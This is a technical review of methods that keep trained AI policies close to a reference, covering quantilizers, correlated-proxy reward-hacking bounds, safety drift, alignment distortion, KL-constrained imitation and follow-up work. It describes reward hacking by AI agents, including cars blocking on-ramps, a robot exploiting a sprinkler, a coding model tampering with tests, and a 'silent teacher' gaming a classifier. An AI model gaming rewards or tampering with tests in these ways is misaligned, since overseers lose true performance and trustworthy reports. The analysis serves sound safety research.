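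Suppose the baseline's proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and its average hidden cost, $k$, is 1. Imitating the baseline then guarantees an average net reward of 49. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has an average proxy reward of 99.5, but its average hidden cost could be as high as 100, so it guarantees only −0.5. The best guarantee is about 86, at $q \approx 0.14$. If $k$ were 0.1, the best choice would be $q \approx 0.045$. Choosing $q$ well therefore requires an estimate of $k$, which is hard to get because $k$ depends on costs the designers forgot to include in the proxy.

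The guarantee also relies on the hidden part being bounded above. People's ordinary behaviour may do a great deal of good that the score doesn't include, and a quantilizer can discard the actions responsible. Carey proved that if the hidden part has no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation of the baseline has any guarantee. If losses have a limit but gains do not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximizing the proxy. The blog post *when to use quantilization* argues that the unlimited case is the right model for a fully general autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have large later effects. A quantilizer looks more suitable for a narrow task where doing somewhat better than a person is enough.

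Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with recorded human play. In one of them, the proxy was how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and an agent trained on it leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating the top-scoring fraction of the recordings. They achieved more true reward than the proxy-maximizing agents in all three tasks. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also did much better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, driving and video pinball, even though pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games.

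Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If a language model quantilized each token separately with $q = 0.5$, a particular 40-token response could become $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as likely. Costs that add up from token to token would still grow by a factor of at most 2, but that limit doesn't cover harm that depends on the whole response, as with working instructions for a crime.

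MIRI also discusses the objection that an agent seeking only a good enough result might get it by building an unrestrained maximizer. A quantilizer does this at most $1/q$ times as often as its baseline, so the risk again depends on how often the baseline does it.

### Reward hacking as a fall below the baseline

Quantilizers need no assumption that the proxy is good. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) observes that designers usually choose a proxy because it follows the true reward in the situations they have in mind. Average vehicle speed, for instance, is a reasonable proxy for smooth traffic as long as people drive normally. The paper defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under a baseline policy, and reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and ending up with less true reward than that baseline. In the paper's traffic simulation,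 cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited forever.

The same policy serves as the harm threshold, the reference for a penalty and the source of the data on which the correlation depends. Write $\rho$ for the correlation, $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference, and $\Delta R$ and $\Delta \tilde R$ for the changes in average true and proxy reward after training. Their main theorem is

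$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde R}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\;\chi^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy from the reference. There is one further condition, on support: the trained policy must never do anything that has zero probability under the reference. If it did, the correlation would carry no information about how good that behaviour was.

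The proof compares the standardized proxy with $\rho$ times the standardized true reward. Under the reference, their difference has mean zero and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy at chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ can shift the average of any quantity by at most the square root of the product of its variance and $\chi^2$. The square root in the theorem is therefore the largest part of the proxy's gain that could be false.

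Suppose training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. The right-hand side is positive only while $\chi^2$ is below $1/(1-\rho^2)$. That threshold is about 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5. The same inequality shows that a policy can't gain one standard deviation of proxy reward with a $\chi^2$ below 1, so the useful range is narrow:

| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed change at correlation 0.8 | Guaranteed change at correlation 0.5 |
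|---|---|---|
| 1 (the minimum) | +0.50 | +0.27 |
| 1.33 | +0.38 | 0 |
| 2.78 | 0 | −0.89 |
| 10 | −1.12 | −3.48 |

The changes are measured in standard deviations of the true reward. A negative number means the policy might have become worse than the reference by that much, not that it has.

#### The correlation depends on rare responses

The earlier three-response example illustrates the theorem. Let A and B have true rewards equal to their proxy rewards, 0 and 1, and the exploit C have a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −10.

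If the reference gives C a probability of 1 in 10,000, the correlation is 0.80, but the KL-penalized optimum has a $\chi^2$ of about 4,260. The theorem then allows a fall of up to 23 standard deviations, and the actual fall is 21. If the reference gives C a probability of 1 in 100 million, the correlation is 0.99998 and the optimum's $\chi^2$ is 3.7. The theorem then guarantees a gain of 0.43 standard deviations, which is almost exactly the actual gain.

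The theorem's warning is right in both cases, but a developer has to know the correlation to use it. A developer who scored 1,000 responses from the riskier reference would have a 90% chance of never seeing C. Without C, the measured correlation would be exactly 1, because A and B have identical true and proxy rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest subtracting $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, with $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so the recommended penalty would be zero.

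A language model always meets the support condition, but $\chi^2$ can still be very large. If the baseline gives a response a probability of 1 in 100 million and the trained policy gives it 1%, $\chi^2$ is about 10,000.

#### What a bad reference does to the guarantee

A policy can pass this test for reward hacking and still be poor if the reference is poor. Laidlaw and colleagues proved as a corollary that the trained policy's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most the reference's shortfall minus the guaranteed gain. The trained policy is therefore nearly optimal if the reference is, but a bad reference can leave a large shortfall unless the guaranteed gain is large.

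The guaranteed gain may also be zero. They constructed cases, for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, in which a better policy exists within the reference's support but the theorem's bound is never positive. Maximizing the bound then does no better than keeping the reference policy, which avoids reward hacking but brings no improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework and keeps the reference policy's true reward as the threshold.

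### Occupancy measures

For a chatbot that gives a single response, the divergence in the theorem compares probabilities of responses. An agent that acts many times also changes the situations it will face later. The theorem covers this case by comparing occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

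$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \geq 0} P_t(s,a)\, \gamma^t$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ is an action, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards of all state-action pairs, each weighted by this measure.

The usual KL penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each state, and small differences can add up over many steps. Suppose one action leads to an inescapable bad state, and the reference policy takes that action in 0.1% of steps. Raising that rate to 1% adds only 0.014 nats of KL divergence per step, but over 100 steps it raises the chance of ending up in the bad state from 9.5% to 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general lower bound on the change in true reward.

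Computing the divergence between occupancy measures directly is impractical in large environments, so they trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions. They used its output to estimate how much more often the trained policy visited each state-action pair than the baseline did. They alternated between training this network and training the policy with PPO.

The experiments compared the penalties in five environments. The traffic simulation used a model of human driving as the reference. In the pandemic simulation, the policy set lockdown rules, and the proxy left out their political consequences. In the glucose simulation, the policy gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. The language model experiment treated a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In the last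 environment, a toy world, a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Action-level KL | Action-level chi-squared | Occupancy chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
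| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as action-level | Not run |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The numbers are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better. Without a penalty, reward hacking occurred in every environment. In glucose control, policies trained with either action-level penalty scored slightly below the reference, while the occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. Giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the action probabilities, but the patient's glucose eventually leaves the healthy range. The action-level results in the pandemic simulation are within noise of the reference.

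The pandemic row also shows that a guarantee of beating the reference can be weak. The occupancy penalty improved on the reference but closed only 11% of the gap. The best variant, which used KL on states alone, closed about a fifth.

Each entry uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward for that method. Developers who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way, so they should expect worse results. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the occupancy and chi-squared penalties performed well over a wider range of strengths.

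For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent because the prompts come from a fixed source, the model gives one response to each, and nothing it does affects the next prompt. The only remaining choice is between KL and chi-squared, and chi-squared had a small advantage of 0.13. The two kinds of penalty are no longer equivalent when a model holds a conversation over several turns or uses tools, since its earlier actions then affect what it sees later.

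### Safety drift under verifiable rewards

A developer may also care about behavior the reward does not measure, such as whether a model trained on mathematics still refuses dangerous requests. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies this for verifiable rewards, which are 1 if an automatic check finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. It defines safety drift as the change in the probability of a safe response from the reference policy to the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized reward.

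Their model sorts responses into paths, such as different ways of reasoning. Each path has a fixed probability of success $g$ and a fixed probability of being safe $s$. The optimum multiplies the reference probability of each path by $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales, so the drift for a given prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,\, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}.$$

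If safety and success are statistically independent under the reference, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

Independence fails when unsafe behavior makes a high score more likely. Suppose a coding model tampers with the tests in 1% of its attempts and always passes when it does. In the other 99%, it works honestly and passes 20% of the time. With a very weak penalty, the optimal policy produces only passing attempts, and 4.8% of those involve tampering, so the safe share falls from 99% to 95.2%.

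For cases like this, Cho and colleagues give a worst-case limit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ on the drift. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the limit is vacuous once $\chi^2$ reaches 1. In the coding example, $\chi^2$ is 3.8. More generally, if each path either always passes or always fails and the penalty is very weak, the optimum's $\chi^2$ is $1/p - 1$, where $p$ is the reference's success rate. The limit is then vacuous for every problem the reference solves half the time or less, which are the problems where training can help most.

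The original proof applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the safety score itself. Subtracting the reference's average safety $p_s$ from the score first gives a more useful limit, $\sqrt{p_s(1-p_s)\,\chi^2}$. For a reference that is safe 99% of the time, the limit at $\chi^2 = 1$ drops from 100 percentage points to 10. In the coding example, the new limit is 19 points, and the actual drift is 3.8. A safe reference therefore gives a stronger guarantee, which the original limit does not show.

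#### What the benchmarks found

Cho and colleagues took six models trained with verifiable rewards and two trained by supervised fine-tuning, and compared each with the model it started from. They tested the models on 1,418 harmful prompts from five datasets, and one automated judge classified each response as harmful or not. The average share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after training with verifiable rewards and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

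The results on the largest dataset, with 1,000 prompts, are less uniform:

| Model before training | Harmful rate before | Training | Harmful rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | Verifiable rewards, GRPO | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6% | Verifiable rewards, REINFORCE++ | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | Verifiable rewards, GRPO | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 17.1% |
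| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3% | Verifiable rewards, code | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | Supervised (s1.1) | 50.3% |

On this dataset, only the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B became safer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself gave harmful responses to most of the prompts, and the safer of the two still gave them 38% of the time. The other four models became more harmful, though most of the increases were small. The 32-billion-parameter model's increase, from 9.9% to 15.7%, is well outside the sampling error, but that model showed little or no increase on the other four datasets.

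If drift had been zero, as the theorem predicts under independence, Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have stayed at 62.6%. A guarantee of no drift preserves whatever safety the reference has, and that model had little.

The averages also make the comparison with supervised fine-tuning look more direct than it is. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored 13.3%. Training with verifiable rewards raised this to 16.7%, while the two supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. The supervised models had trained on different data and changed much more, so training with verifiable rewards may have preserved safety partly because it changed the model so little.

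The theorem probably does not explain the measurements, because it describes the optimum for each prompt separately. For a request to write hate speech, a mathematics reward is the same whatever the model answers, so the optimum on that prompt is the reference itself. In practice, training on mathematics changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. The benchmarks measure this side effect, which the theorem leaves out. The trained models were also probably far from the optimum. The penalty strength for the 32-billion-parameter model was 0.001, weak enough that the optimal model would almost always solve any problem the reference sometimes solves, but the trained model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

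### The best policy near the reference

A method that never changes the reference policy gets a perfect score when compared only with that policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) sets a higher standard by comparing a method with the best policy in a KL ball around the reference, which is the set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of it.

They also drop the assumption that everyone wants the same thing. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and the aim is a high average utility. A user prefers response $y_1$ to $y_0$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y_1) - u(y_0)))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model and $\kappa$ measures how consistently people choose what they value more. The paper calls this quantity beta, but it is unrelated to penalty strength. If a user picks the worst possible response over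 the best one 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is 4.6.

The distortion of a training method is the average utility of the best policy in the ball divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee less than

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

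which is 2.34 at $\kappa = 4.6$.

Comparisons don't contain enough information to do better. Suppose 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50-50, because the few users with strong preferences exactly balance the many with weak ones. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of the others, but it is impossible to identify from the data.

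| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training with a learned reward | Between about $\kappa$ and the order of $\kappa^2$ | At least exponential in $\kappa$ |
| DPO | Same | Same |
| Nash learning | About $\kappa/2$, the best possible | About $\kappa/2$, the best possible |

The entries are for large $\kappa$. If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, the distortion of the standard method and DPO has no upper limit at any $\kappa$.

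#### How a reference can mislead the standard method

Gölz and colleagues prove the exponential result with a construction that, at $\kappa = 4.6$, has three responses: popular, decent and niche. Ninety-six percent of users value the popular response at 1, the decent one at 0.22 and the niche one at 0. The other 4% value only the niche response, at 1. The average utilities are 0.96, 0.21 and 0.04.

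Suppose the comparison data contains the popular response 200 times as often as either of the others. Nearly all the evidence about the decent and niche responses then comes from comparisons with the popular one, which they usually lose. The niche response wins 4.9% of these comparisons, and the decent response wins 4.6%. A single reward model fitted to this data gives the niche response a slightly higher reward, although users prefer the decent response to it 70% of the time in direct comparisons.

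This would do no harm if training could choose the popular response, but the reference can prevent that. Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between decent and niche and almost never gives the popular response. A budget of 0.69 nats is enough to put all the probability on either decent or niche, but too small to give the popular response a noticeable probability if the reference makes it rare enough. The standard method therefore chooses niche. Average utility falls from 0.125 under the reference to 0.04, whereas the best policy within the budget achieves 0.21.

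The failure occurs only when the data policy differs greatly from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the standard method can be when the two policies are the same.

#### What Nash learning guarantees

Nash learning from human feedback searches for a policy in the ball that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against every other policy in the ball. It does this without fitting a reward. In the example, it selects the decent response.

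The proof is short. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy in the ball, because that policy is one of its possible opponents. The logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the possible range of utilities, so a win rate gives a bound on the ratio of average utilities. The argument works for any reference, budget and source of comparison pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. It also works with a chi-squared limit in place of KL.

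At $\kappa = 4.6$, the Nash policy achieves at least 43% of the best average utility in the ball. The reference is also in the ball, so the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the reference. Its average utility could still be lower than the reference's, because a majority with weak preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones. A policy could meet the Nash guarantee and still count as reward hacking under the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use.

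The ball excludes any response that the reference makes too unlikely to reach within the budget. In the example, Nash learning has a distortion of 1 but an average utility of only 0.21, while the popular response, which lies outside the ball, would give 0.96. A larger budget would admit that response, but also any rare response that is harmful.

Gölz and colleagues fix the size of the ball in advance because, if the benchmark were the best policy no further from the reference than the trained one, a method that always returned the reference would be compared only with itself and would score a perfect 1. But developers normally use a penalty instead of a fixed budget, and the guarantee for penalized Nash learning does set the size of the ball by the trained policy's own distance from the reference. When the penalty is strong, the policy hardly moves, so the guarantee compares it with little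 more than the reference.

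## When the baseline only imitates a trusted policy

Developers can use a policy as a reference only if they can compute the probabilities it gives to actions. The policy they trust is often the behaviour of a group of careful people, which they can only record. They therefore train one model to imitate the recorded behaviour, and penalize the model they are aligning for departing from that imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people, even if the imitator reasons ideally from its data. The paper assumes only that the people avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.

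### Why closeness does not carry over

Imitation training makes $D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ small, where $\tau$ is the trusted policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the imitator. This divergence is an average over what the people did, so it becomes large if the imitator gives too little probability to their actual behaviour, but hardly changes if the imitator gives a little probability to things they never do. Reinforcement learning with a penalty then keeps $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ small for the trained policy $\pi$, but safety requires a small $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$.

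With ordinary distances, if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C (the triangle inequality). KL divergence has no such property. Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample with only two actions, one of them harmful. Suppose the people never take the harmful action, while the imitator and the trained model each take it 0.5% of the time. The divergence from the people to the imitator is 0.005 nats, and from the trained model to the imitator it is zero, but from the trained model to the people it is infinite.

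The gap has a simple formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\tau}\right]$$

The penalty controls the first term. The second term measures how much the imitator overestimates the people's probabilities, averaged over what the trained model does. Imitation training averages over what the people do instead, so it puts almost no limit on this term.

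The problem can arise even when no probability is exactly zero. If the people take the harmful action once in a million times, the imitator once in a thousand, and the trained model 10% of the time, the imitation error is only 0.001 nats. The penalty is 0.37 nats, while the trained model's divergence from the people is 1.06 nats.

### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

An optimizer can exploit this gap only if the imitator overestimates the probability of behaviour that earns a high reward. To find out whether it would, Cohen and colleagues analyze Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The imitator's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every program that could predict the next action. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that predict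 the recorded actions well gain weight.

The complexity of something, written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that produces or recognizes it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost always needs a program about as long as the record. Elaborate behaviour can also have low complexity. A program that searches for the best chess move is much shorter than a list of all the moves it would choose. Similarly, "do whatever maximizes this reward" can be a short program even if the resulting behaviour is complicated.

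Now suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time. For every program that predicts the people's actions, there is a slightly longer twin. The twin makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, and from then on it predicts the actions of a policy that nearly maximizes the agent's reward. The twin needs at most this many extra bits:

$$\Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

The first term covers recognizing the event, and the second covers computing the reward function $U$. The third covers the search's stopping condition. It is the complexity of the product of the target value $v$ and $\xi$, the probability that the mixture assigned to the history so far. One can often choose $v$ to make this product a simple number. The constant $d$ covers the search routine and a few "if" statements.

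The twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original program's weight. The two make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no record of earlier behaviour can favour one over the other. When $E$ happens, all the twins together therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The imitator must give every later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy $\pi^*$ gives it, and so

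$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) < \Delta \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\Delta \text{ nats.}$$

The theorem as stated has a larger constant, but the proof gives this one.

The bound covers everything the agent does after $E$, however long it runs. The agent draws on its budget once to switch to the new behaviour and uses almost none of it to continue. Before $E$, it can save its whole budget by imitating the reference.

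The one-time term $\Delta$ may still be large. If it is 800 bits, the size of a 100-character program, it comes to about 555 nats. A limit of 10 nats for a single response would then rule out the switch. But an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate 555 nats in 55,500 tokens, so the theorem is more worrying for agents that run for a long time than for chatbots that answer one question.

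#### Why more data hardly helps

The bound doesn't depend on how safely the recorded people behaved. Recording them for longer helps, but only because simple events gradually stop being new. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest one in their second month.

They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events such as "step number $T$ arrives". Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event ahead, but it may be so far off that no real agent would reach it.

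Looking only at the near future gives nearly the same answer. Between any step $t$ and step $2t$, some step number is a power of two, and specifying it takes roughly $\log_2 \log_2 t$ bits plus a constant. That is about 4.3 bits after a million steps and 5.3 after a trillion, so a million times as much data adds only about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to the bound on the optimizer's penalty.

Limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL. This distance is the largest difference in the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize expected reward, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself. A limit of 1% could allow a harmful action 1% of the time even if the people never take it, whereas any finite limit on KL measured from the people themselves would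 rule it out.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. They trained a small network to adjust Mixtral's token probabilities, and the adjusted model played a teacher. Unmodified Mixtral played the student and was also the reference policy. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

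A fixed penalty per token worked badly. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the teacher from learning. The researchers instead built into the network a hard limit on the total KL divergence of a conversation. They ran three experiments with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because its teacher earned much less reward than the others.

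The teachers drifted towards saying nothing, because the classifier scored an empty student reply as neutral, at 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. The teachers used much of their KL budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it added little divergence. A budget of 20 nats also let the teacher switch from double to single spacing, which made room for still more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably.

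GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of the two.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers also retrained the teachers on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the budget per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per token is low.

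Cohen and colleagues argue that the teachers had moved further from people than from Mixtral. They point out that $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." Their guess is plausible, but they did not measure it. The number also supports the conclusion directly only if the trained teacher always behaves this way. If it did so half the time, a rate of one in 22,000 would imply a divergence of at least 4.3 nats, not 10, and silent teachers would have to be much rarer in the data for the conclusion to hold.

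The authors say that the experiment does not directly validate their theorem, because both Mixtral and the reinforcement learning were too weak. The experiment illustrates that an imitator can assign probability to simple, unusual behaviour and that an optimizer can amplify that behaviour. It does not confirm that behaviour is simple *because* it nearly maximizes reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian predictor, and nothing unprecedented had to happen before the teacher changed its behaviour. The evidence comes from one task with an obviously flawed reward.

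### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy is to replace the imitator's average with a minimum. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed such a pessimistic imitator. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight and keeps a top set. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it:

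$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{top set}} \nu(a \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The minimums for the two actions are 60% and 10%, which leaves 30% unassigned, so the imitator queries the demonstrator for an action 30% of the time.

Taking the minimum across models instead of the average deals with the twins in Theorem 1. Every twin adds some probability to the behaviour it predicts when the models are averaged, which the optimizer can exploit. A strange model can only lower probabilities under a minimum, so disagreement between models leads to a request for help.

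If the top set contains the true trusted policy, then $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h) \leq \tau(a \mid h)$ for every action. The second term in the formula for the gap can then never be positive, which gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) \leq D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A KL budget measured from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people it imitates. The upper bound it places on the probability of a harmful event depends on how often those people would cause one.

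The probability that the top set always contains the true policy is at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is the weight the imitator initially gave that policy. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in 100 million, the probability is at least 99%. But developers don't know $w$, so they have to guess it to choose $\alpha$. The result also requires the imitator's collection of models to include the true policy exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many realistic settings.

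#### The cost of asking

An optimizer constrained to stay close to this reference must sometimes be allowed to refuse to act. In the example above, the minimum probabilities add up to 70%, so any policy that always picks an action must diverge from the reference by at least $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$ nats at that step. Where the models disagree completely, no finite limit on divergence is loose enough to let the agent act, so it can only ask for help.

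Requests do become rarer with experience. The sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking has an expected value of at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. This rules out asking at a constant rate forever, but the number can be absurdly large. In a toy example, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit is about $10^{50}$. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator actually asked about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever left.

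#### Why no practical version exists yet

The toy problem was easy because the models split into independent yes-or-no preferences. For general behaviour, the imitator would have to compare the weights of an enormous number of programs after every action. Restricting the collection to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable but still impractical.

Ordinary language model training doesn't provide what the minimum requires either. It produces one predictor, which approximates the average, but the minimum requires all the serious alternatives behind that average. Several separately trained models might stand in for those alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility. They therefore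 report no experiment on their own remedy.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

The most similar practical method combines several models, some of which may be malicious. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, draw a response from one of $k$ models at random and compute its probability under each model. They accept it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these values divided by the average of all $k$. If none of $R$ attempts succeeds, the method abstains. They prove that, even if no one knows which models are safest, the risk of an unsafe response is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models.

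They tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s = 2$ never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts when $R$ was 1 and on none when $R$ was 4. With only 30 prompts, these results are still consistent with an unsafe rate as high as 12%.

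This method only needs to sample responses and compute their probabilities, which developers can do with ordinary language models. However, two harmless models may put their probability on differently worded answers. The overlap between their distributions can shrink exponentially with the length of the response, so the method might almost always abstain on long text. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. Neither method establishes that any of its models stays close to a trusted person, and models that learned from similar data could share the same mistake.

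Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, avoid the Bayesian calculation by having the agent ask a mentor when its situation is too far from anything it has seen. They prove that the agent eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent. The agent needs a reliable measure of how similar two situations are, and the guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the bound on the total shortfall over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers this is about $T^{0.95}$, which is barely slower than the linear growth that a constant rate of mistakes would produce.

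*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), which shares an author with the original paper, tries a design without a KL penalty. The agent believes that rewards could be extremely negative, although the real ones lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever the value it expects falls below a threshold, a mentor takes over. The paper proves that the optimizing part of the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple unsafe event before a mentor has done so. This agent, too, relies on an ideal Bayesian predictor that no computer can run.

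Replacing such a predictor with a learned approximation can undo much of the protection. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyzes a model whose average error on its training data is small. The error can grow in proportion to how many times more often the deployed agent reaches a situation than the training data did, multiplied by $2^{K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the true environment. If the agent reaches a situation 20 times as often and $K$ is 10 bits, the product is about 20,000. Suwandi studies predictions of the environment's responses, not of people's actions, but an approximate imitator has the same weakness, because its training data gives it the least information about the rare situations that an optimizer may seek out. As of June 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) still listed efficiently approximating a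 Bayesian posterior with calibrated uncertainty as an open problem.

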